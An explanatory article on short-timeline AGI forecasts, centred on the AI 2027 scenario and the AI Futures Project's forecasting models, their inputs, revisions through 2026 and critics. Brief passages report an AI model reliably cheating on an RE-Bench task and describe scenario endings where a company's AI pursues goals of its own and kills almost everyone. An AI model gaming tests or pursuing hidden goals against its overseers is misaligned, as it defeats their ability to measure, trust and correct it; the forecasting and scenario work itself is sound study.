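# Short-timeline AGI forecasts: how they are made, how they have fared, and the objection that they neglect present harms

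## What a short-timeline forecast predicts

Short-timeline AGI forecasts are published predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, will probably arrive within a few years. Some give a single date, while others spread probabilities over many years or tell a dated story of how events might unfold. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then research at a leading American AI company during 2027, and in one of its two endings the company has AI far beyond human ability by that December. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

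Some heads of AI companies name dates in the same range. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years off, and in 2026 he changed his forecast to 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In November 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their dates sharply earlier, after the research nonprofit METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even most people who fear an AI takeover think the extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months, and many premises of the argument remain in dispute.

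### What the dates refer to

Forecasters date several different events, and these may lie years apart.

The earliest milestone concerns programming. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defined a *superhuman coder*. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run thirty copies of this AI for every human research engineer it employs, and each copy would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers the coding that AI research needs but not the choice of experiments. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, later switched to a somewhat weaker milestone, the *automated coder*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

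A *superhuman AI researcher* must also choose experiments well, a skill that forecasters call research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined it as an AI that does the job of the best human AI researcher, with the same thirtyfold advantage in speed and numbers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it roughly as AI good enough that the company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

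AGI is broader than either, because it includes work outside the AI industry. The AI Futures Project calls an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks a *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI). *Superintelligence* is further off still. Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly define it as an AI whose lead over the best professional in every cognitive field is twice that professional's lead over the median one.

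One person can therefore hold several dates at once. In April 2025 Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, gave even odds of a superhuman coder by 2030 and of AGI by 2031. Two people's dates may also differ because they refer to different milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the near-complete automation of AI research and development, while Hassabis's 2028 or 2029 refers to AI at human level in general, so readers can't tell from the dates alone which forecaster expects faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other end points that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first large effect on the physical world and the moment after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome.

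Forecasts are also conditional, which makes them difficult to score. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no pandemic or other large catastrophe, no serious supply-chain disruption, and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves. The forecast of November 2026 likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments stopped the largest training runs next spring and 2027 passed without the predicted advances, the forecast would be neither confirmed nor refuted.

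Even when forecasters use the same definition of AGI and the same conditions, they can agree about how AI will score on benchmarks (standard tests) and disagree about when AGI will come. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think a high benchmark score is evidence of progress towards human-level AI.

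### Why coding comes first

Forecasters focus on programming because AI companies could use automated programmers to develop better AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into selecting experiments and implementing them, where implementing means writing, running and monitoring the code. They expect AI to master implementation first, because there is plenty of code to train on and a program is easier to grade than a research idea. Human scientists would then direct large teams of AI agents to carry out their experiments.

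Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that with AI, coding becomes about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about 5 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to argue about the results. If coding took up half of a project's time, eliminating it would make the project only twice as fast. A fivefold gain therefore requires either that coding take up a much larger share or that AI save time elsewhere. Kokotajlo and Lifland do count other savings, such as those from having more freedom to choose which projects to do first. They call the breakdown their current best guess.

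Faster research would produce better AI, which would speed up research again. The forecast puts most weight on improvements in software, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity. Its median estimate is that this loop would lead from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the forecast range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

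### Four ways to get a date

Much of the trend-based work uses METR's *time horizon*, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI that succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person one hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour, though the AI itself may need only a few minutes. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which Lifland and Jurkovic used as their starting point. The horizon also depends on which tasks are tested, so an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour may not be able to do half of the hour-long jobs in an office.

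Some forecasts extend a measured trend. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year and takes it as a hint that AGI is about three years away at the median, though its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growing from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes a little over seven doublings, or more than four years at the old rate and a little over two at the new one. Forecasters must also decide what horizon counts as reaching the milestone. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half, and Lifland's was ten years.

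**Counting computing power.** The scenario puts the number of arithmetic operations used in training at 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁷ for its fictional successor, Agent-1. A forecaster can estimate how much computing a milestone needs and when a company will have it. *Effective compute* combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, so a method that halves the computing needed for a given ability counts the same as doubling the chips. Nobody has yet seen an automated coder, so forecasters have to estimate its requirement indirectly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) inferred it from time horizons, AI companies' revenue and their preferred measure, *uplift*, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

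Some forecasts come from polling people. Lifland and Jurkovic also had three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The forecasters' combined median was 2033, later than either Lifland's or Jurkovic's. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) a conditional question. If AI came to beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, how likely would a threefold acceleration of AI progress be? The median answer was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters, which is fairly low given that the question assumed a very capable AI. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect similar estimates from anyone who wants to contribute.

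Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the AI 2027 scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from over 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said that every added detail makes the story more useful to argue with but less likely to come true as written. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include a drastic event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once over two years.

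In practice, forecasters combine these methods. Lifland and Jurkovic built two models, then used their judgement to adjust the results and reach what they call an all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025 they added a notice that the work "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because the evidence is too thin for them to extrapolate conclusively.

### Median, mode and interval

The title of *AI 2027* has caused much confusion about what its authors believed. The *mode* of a forecast is its single most likely year. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over the decades after that, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50% that year. AGI forecasts often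 have this lopsided shape because the event cannot come earlier than now and could come very late.

When *AI 2027* was published, its writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI (the mode), but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The scenario used 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when drafting began in early 2024. His view changed shortly before publication, and moving the plot by a year would have required extensive rewriting. The foreword did not explain this until November 2025. When the group published a new model at the end of that year, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and so overstated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group conceded that it had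 not reported its old medians very prominently.

An *80% interval* gives the spread of a forecast, leaving a 10% chance that the event comes before the interval and a 10% chance that it comes after. Lifland's all-things-considered interval for a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, with a median of 2030, and Jurkovic's ran from 2026 to 2040, with a median of 2028. Quoting only the medians makes both forecasters sound much more certain than they were.

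Company leaders often give dates without probabilities. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks how likely Anthropic considered its own prediction, since "we expect" suggests more than 50% but the company's other statements were less clear.

### Who is arguing

The AI Futures Project, based in Berkeley, California, and led by former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, produces the forecasts at the centre of the dispute. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI systems and supplies many of the measurements the forecasters use.

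Critics of the modelling argue that the forecast dates depend more on assumptions than on data. Some of the evidence comes from METR itself, where a researcher found that changing a single setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, instead criticises the measurements, arguing that AI does far worse at real research work inside companies than its benchmark results suggest.

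"AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. Critics concerned with present harms, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, object that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI systems already injure or exploit.

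## How AI 2027 arrived at its dates

### Writing the story

Lifland wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, before the group had a timelines model. The date came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was then 2027. Lifland later told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, where they often failed to notice mistakes or abandon approaches that weren't working. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so Kokotajlo thought a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough. He also thought that, on current trends, AI would reach the top score on every available benchmark by 2027 or even 2026.

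Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they worked through the story period by period with no particular ending in mind. In the first version they finished, the leading company sees signs that its AI has goals of its own but keeps racing against China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. They then wrote a second branch, from roughly the same premises, in which the company slows down and things go better.

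Lifland told AXRP that the second branch let the team work out what success would require. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried to write a version that would still end well if making the AI safe took longer than a two- or three-month slowdown, but couldn't think of believable politics to go with it. So in the published version, the company's safety work succeeds partly through luck.

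The AI Futures Project explored the politics in tabletop exercises. According to its *About Us* page, a game takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group considers this the last point in the story that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because it thinks major governments are unlikely to intervene before then and no company is likely to have security good enough to keep China out. Most games end with superintelligence, but by very different routes. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not others, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

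Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They still think it is worth attempting, just as it is worth the American military's time to rehearse a war over Taiwan. Writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions they had missed and change their minds about how likely some events were. Specific claims also let people check later who was right. The group offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the story, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also took bets, including one for $100 at even odds on whether a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028. Most of the bets people offered were essentially about whether AI research would take off in 2027 or 2028, and the group did not want to bet on that repeatedly.

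The supplements shaped the story to different degrees. Co-author Romeo Dean did most of his forecasting of computing power early, and the group copied his numbers into the text. For the AI's goals, the authors wrote out several hypotheses and put the likeliest one in the story. The timelines and takeoff supplements came late, when the plot was already hard to change. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing between milestones, but that otherwise these two supplements mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The timelines model is therefore better seen as a check on a date Kokotajlo had already chosen. Its agreement with the story is weaker evidence than if the model had come first, because the people who picked its inputs already knew the plot.

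### The trend behind the model

The first of the two forecasting methods extends METR's March 2025 finding that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured on a collection of software and research tasks, was doubling every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) also found signs that growth had been faster since 2024. It projected that AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years if the results carried over to real software work.

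Lifland and Jurkovic started from a 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons at about two doublings, or a factor of four, so a 15-minute horizon at 80% corresponds to about an hour at 50%. If an AI succeeds at a task half the time today, its successors should succeed 80% of the time 14 months from now.

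Task length matters much more to an AI than to a good human programmer, who can write both short programs and long ones. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* attributes the difference to training. A company can train an AI on a billion next-word predictions, but not on a billion attempts to found a business or fight a war. People need far fewer examples, and they also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. People given a hard task by METR's researchers usually did better with more time, while an AI working beyond its horizon soon stopped improving.

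METR had chosen one month of work as the threshold for AI with large economic effects, partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. The seven-month trend reaches this threshold in 2030, and the faster recent trend in 2027. The AI Futures Project wanted a date for a more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. It also replaced METR's single numbers with ranges and allowed for the trend to change.

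### Method 1: extending the time horizon

METR's data showed the horizon doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the second figure came from very few models. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, the horizon had doubled every 2.5 months since late 2023. The long trend was more robust than the recent ones. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

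They disagreed much more about the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half, with an interval from 16 to 4,000 hours (two working years). He pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes on the same measure, largely because people give up on difficult tasks, so AI might surpass people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached months.

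Lifland first estimated that difficult coding projects at an AI company take six months. He then raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real work in several ways, mainly in giving an AI clearer feedback. METR's testers were also unfamiliar with the code, like new employees, and took 5 to 18 times longer than necessary to fix problems in METR's own software. Inflated human times can make an AI's horizon look longer than it is. The top of Lifland's interval was 1,200 years, because he thought an AI might need to score that high on METR's scale before it could handle a project of several months at a real company.

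The next input is the shape of the curve. Growth is *exponential* if every doubling takes equally long, *superexponential* if each takes less time than the one before, and *subexponential* if each takes more. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential and 10% to subexponential, while Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. Each doubling took 10% less time than the last in the superexponential case and 10% more in the subexponential case.

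The main argument that the trend will speed up is that long tasks draw on the same general skills, such as planning, keeping track of progress and recovering from mistakes. Lifland told AXRP that an AI that can do a 100-year task needs to learn little more to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks means picking up many unrelated skills. He also argued that an AI better than the best human at every task would have no limit on its horizon, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes unlimited. The faster trend since 2024 fits this view, but it could also be a one-off gain from companies starting to train for long tasks. Lifland thought superexponential growth was probably right, but he gave the two main curves equal odds because he wasn't sure the data supported him and many people disagreed.

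Lifland and Jurkovic gave a median estimate of four months for AI to become as fast and cheap as their definition of a superhuman coder requires, with an interval from half a month to 30 months. They would have estimated about seven months if AI had started at human cost and speed, but AI models were already completing METR's tasks roughly five times faster than people and, on average, five to ten times more cheaply. They then subtracted about 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than the ones they sell.

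The last adjustment is for AI's own help with AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. As AI approaches the superhuman coder, algorithmic progress in the model speeds up, until on arrival it is 5.5 times as fast as it would be without AI in Jurkovic's median estimate and 8.5 times in Lifland's. (A coding error, which they disclosed in December 2025, made the model overestimate the speed-up along the way.)

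A computer program then picks a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates when the superhuman coder arrives, and repeats this many times. If 30% of the runs reach the milestone by a certain date, the forecast is a 30% chance of reaching it by then. Most of the ranges are *lognormal*, meaning that a value more than twice the median is as likely as one less than half of it. This stretches the results towards late dates, which is one reason the intervals run decades past the medians.

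### A worked example

In this example, the effect of the threshold and the curve is calculated by hand from the central inputs, before any adjustment for cost and speed, unreleased models or AI's help.

Lifland and Jurkovic count in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours and ten years is 20,000. Growth from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is about 73 months, so growth that starts in March 2025 reaches 20,000 hours in spring 2031. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶·³) ÷ 0.1, or about 37 months, and the date is spring 2028. Jurkovic's month and a half is about 250 hours and needs only ten doublings.

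| Months from a 15-minute horizon (arithmetic) | To 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | To 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 | 37 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 71 | 168 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. This delays the superhuman coder by 28 months if every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, but by only about eight if each takes 10% less time than the last. Those shrinking doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and their total never exceeds 45 months, however many there are. On that curve, the horizon reaches even 1,200 years before the end of 2028. This helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic could both get a median of 2027 from the same model despite disagreeing so much about the threshold.

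Lifland's median from the full model was August 2027, earlier than any of the dates in his column. The adjustment for cost and speed makes the date later, so most of the difference probably comes from AI's help with research.

### Method 2: benchmarks and gaps

Method 1 puts every difference between METR's tasks and real work into one number, the required horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic built a second model that starts from an AI able to match the best humans on a benchmark and estimates separately how long each remaining shortcoming would take to overcome. Lifland gave this second model considerably more weight than the first.

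The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as making training code run faster. A program scores each attempt. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks, one because an AI could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5. That is better than about 95% of human attempts, and they estimated that the best human would score about the same.

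Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near the maximum. Fitting such a curve to past RE-Bench scores gave a saturation date sometime in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% interval for that date ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters allowed for dates as late as the start of 2031.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still need close supervision on real eight-hour tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic listed the milestones it would still have to reach and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would close the gap before each one. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so an AI has to pass them in order and the model can add the months together.

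| Gap after RE-Bench (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback: vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects: several codebases that work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation: the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
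| Cost and speed: thirty times as many agents, thirty times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians (arithmetic) | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland estimated that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of a few hours, and that the first milestone required a horizon of about 90 working hours, the middle of his range. He expected the horizon to be doubling about every three months by then, so the five doublings needed would take about 15 months. His simulation gave 18 months, with an interval from two months to 144.

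The estimates for most of the other gaps rest on rougher reasoning. For engineering complexity, Lifland judged that larger codebases were equivalent to two doublings in size, which would take six months at three months each. He halved this to three months because nothing else about the tasks would get harder, then divided and multiplied by six to get a range of half a month to 18 months. For feedback, he wrote down three ranges: how much an AI loses when it can't keep the best of many attempts, what share of the whole problem that is, and how much of it earlier progress would already have solved. He then asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine them. It gave 0.8 to 45 months, which he said seemed roughly right.

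FutureSearch's forecasters were far more pessimistic than Lifland about how well AI would work without feedback. They noted that AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. An AI that makes progress by trying small changes and watching the score may do much worse on a job that has no score. Their total is therefore much larger than Lifland's, even though they expected the horizon to grow faster.

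The simulation treats the gaps as correlated, so if one is difficult in a given run, the others tend to be too. It then shortens the total time to account for AI's help and, as in the first method, subtracts a little for models that companies haven't released. It assumes computing power will grow half as fast from 2029, because companies may not be able to keep raising their spending at the current rate. If a superhuman coder hasn't arrived by about 2028, the contribution of human researchers slows by half as well.

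### The results and the final adjustment

The medians below are for the arrival of a superhuman coder inside the leading company, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | – | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
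| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | – | – |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The May figures are Lifland's alone. He revised both models a month after publication, following suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change was to how the models handle diminishing returns. Each doubling of total research effort now brings the same amount of progress, so AI's help has to keep growing to have the same effect. This delayed the median of the time-horizon extension model by 13 months and that of the benchmarks and gaps model by eight. Lifland also made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which added five months to the first model and barely affected the second. With several smaller changes, the total delays were 18 and 15 months.

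The bottom row shows the forecasters' actual beliefs. It allows for influences that the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the economy, and Lifland also made his dates later because the models might be wrong. His median of 2030 was about three years later than his first model's and more than a year later than his second's. He made this adjustment by judgement rather than calculation, though the May revision later moved his second model's date to March 2030, close to his earlier estimate.

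The forecasters also relied on judgement well before the last row. METR's measurements fixed the starting horizon and narrowed the range of plausible doubling times. They weren't enough to determine what horizon a superhuman coder needs or whether doubling times will keep getting shorter, because no AI had come close to handling tasks that long. The simulation calculates what the forecasters' answers to those questions imply, and running it more times doesn't make the answers more reliable.

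### From the forecasts to the story's dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues set the story's dates using a separate, faster path instead of these medians. On that path, the horizon starts at 30 minutes and first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. The 15% includes the effect of AI's help with research. The superhuman coder arrives when the horizon passes a bit more than a year, which they took to mean about four months of real, messier work. Going from 30 minutes to 2,000 hours, about one working year, takes 12 doublings, which works out to about 23 months. Counting from spring 2025, that gives early 2027, in line with the superhuman coder's arrival in the story in March 2027.

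The later dates come from AI 2027's takeoff forecast, which estimates how long each step would take human researchers without AI, then divides by how much AI would speed them up. It estimates that people would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It also estimates that AI would make algorithmic progress 5 times faster at the start of that step and 25 times faster at the end, which shortens the step to about four months. The scenario allows five months and puts the superhuman researcher in August 2027. In the scenario, an AI vastly better than any human at AI research follows in November, and superintelligence in December.

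In AI 2027, the fictional company's algorithmic progress runs at 1.5 times its normal speed in early 2026, three times in January 2027, ten times in June and about 50 times in September. Computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes overall AI progress only about five times faster. The forecast is better supported through 2026, where it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, AI 2027 describes it as plausible that events would move up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

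The AI Futures Project has joked that several calculations happened to peak in 2027, which was "nice and convenient", and that it named the scenario accordingly. By Lifland's account, though, the date came before the calculations. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for readability, had a later median forecast. At the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the authors had in mind.

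## How the same forecasters revised their model through 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the two models behind *AI 2027* with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. Over the next eleven months the forecasters moved their dates earlier, and by November 2026 they all expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. The table gives their all-things-considered medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland have made forecasts throughout, and their colleague Brendan Halstead published his first dates in August 2026.

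| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
| December 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2031 | – | – |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| January 2026 | AGI | end of 2030 | – | – |
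| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Some neighbouring rows are hard to compare because they give dates for different milestones. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an automated coder, so Lifland's dates slipped in 2025 by more than the table shows. Kokotajlo's January date for AGI is earlier than his December date for a superhuman researcher, probably because he had moved his whole forecast earlier in between. In December he wrote that he had private information that he expected to shorten his timelines within a few months.

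The forecasters also changed what they were forecasting. Until August 2026, their supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of the forecasters had been assuming that nobody would. The AI Futures Project then settled on forecasting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate slowdown would therefore make the dates later than those in the last three rows.

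### How the model works

The AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's research over time. The company's staff, AI systems and chips together produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and more chips raise effective compute. An AI with more effective compute codes better and has better research taste, so it contributes more to the next round of research.

Two things slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find, so each gain takes more research effort than the last, and experiments still need chips and time to run.

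The first stage of the model ends with the automated coder. For the calculation, the forecasters define it as AI that could replace all of a company's programmers and get as much done as they would without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power. In the December version, they estimated what time horizon such an AI would need and used METR's data to convert that horizon into effective compute. METR's trend line extends past growth by date, so it doesn't account for a future chip shortage or for AI speeding up research. In the model, both affect how fast effective compute grows and therefore when the automated coder arrives.

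In the second stage, AI goes from automating coding to matching the best human researcher's taste. The forecasters estimated in August 2026 that the best researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, or if its taste improves quickly as effective compute grows.

By the third stage AI does all the research, and takeoff is fastest if each doubling of its contribution takes less time than the one before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) examines the case where only research taste improves, with no extra chips and no further gains in coding. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, whereas in the AI 2027 takeoff model each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 45 months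 at the new rate and 17 at the old one (own calculation). The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the old model.

The number of chips keeps growing during the model's takeoff, so AI can still improve quickly when taste alone wouldn't be enough. Lifland also thought AI would speed up the design and production of chips, an effect the model leaves out. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three.

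### Why the dates moved later in December 2025

To explain the delay, the forecasters compared the new model with the time-horizon extension they had published in April 2025, using Lifland's central estimates in both. The old model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031.

About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would help less with research before the milestone. The April model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to research, a flaw Lifland had already corrected in May 2025. It also overestimated how much AIs partway to the milestone would speed up research. Half of this overestimate came from the coding error the group disclosed that month, and half from a more optimistic assumption about the path from today's AI to the superhuman coder.

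Expecting slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff added another year. The old model had also treated labour as the only input to better algorithms, and counting the computing power that experiments use added a further year. New estimates of the model's inputs, mainly those for the time horizon, added the last year. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland expected, which accounted for 0.6 years.

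The forecasters said they changed their dates mostly because they had rethought how AI research works, and only partly because of events since April. They also wrote that data supported only some of the model's inputs and that the rest were intuitive guesses.

Lifland's own forecast moved much less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the old model. He didn't fully trust the new one either. With his inputs, its median for an automated coder was late 2030, but he set his own median at mid-2032 in case the model had unknown mistakes or training data ran short. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085.

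The model's result conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away. He mostly went with the model, which gave 2029, but added a year out of caution. He was uneasy about relying so heavily on time horizons. If each doubling took as long as the last, instead of less time, his date from the model would move from 2029 to 2034. The faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI systems would bring it back to 2030.

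He also thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two. He thought the recent acceleration had plausibly come from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from graded attempts. Companies couldn't keep expanding it that fast once it took up most of their training budget.

### Faster progress in early 2026

By April 2026 there was no sign of the slowdown. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements with a steeper trend, and newly tested systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, were keeping up with it. The forecasters lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

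Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the target to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which is a little over six months if each doubling takes four months, and less if doublings are getting shorter. A good part of his move from late 2029 to mid-2028 could therefore come from his impression of one AI system, whereas his change to the doubling time was based on measurements.

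The AI Futures Project also noted how quickly companies had adopted AI coding tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The group estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would put the automated coder in 2028. The forecasters gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting earlier dates than theirs, though they noted that many other researchers expected later ones. The forecasters moved their median dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier.

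### Three ways to date the automated coder

The group had previously used only time horizons to estimate the automated coder's effective compute. The required horizon and the shape of the trend were still as uncertain as in the AI 2027 model, so in August 2026 the group added two alternatives to time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift.

All three methods estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The model runs separately with each estimate, and each forecaster then combines the results using his own weights.

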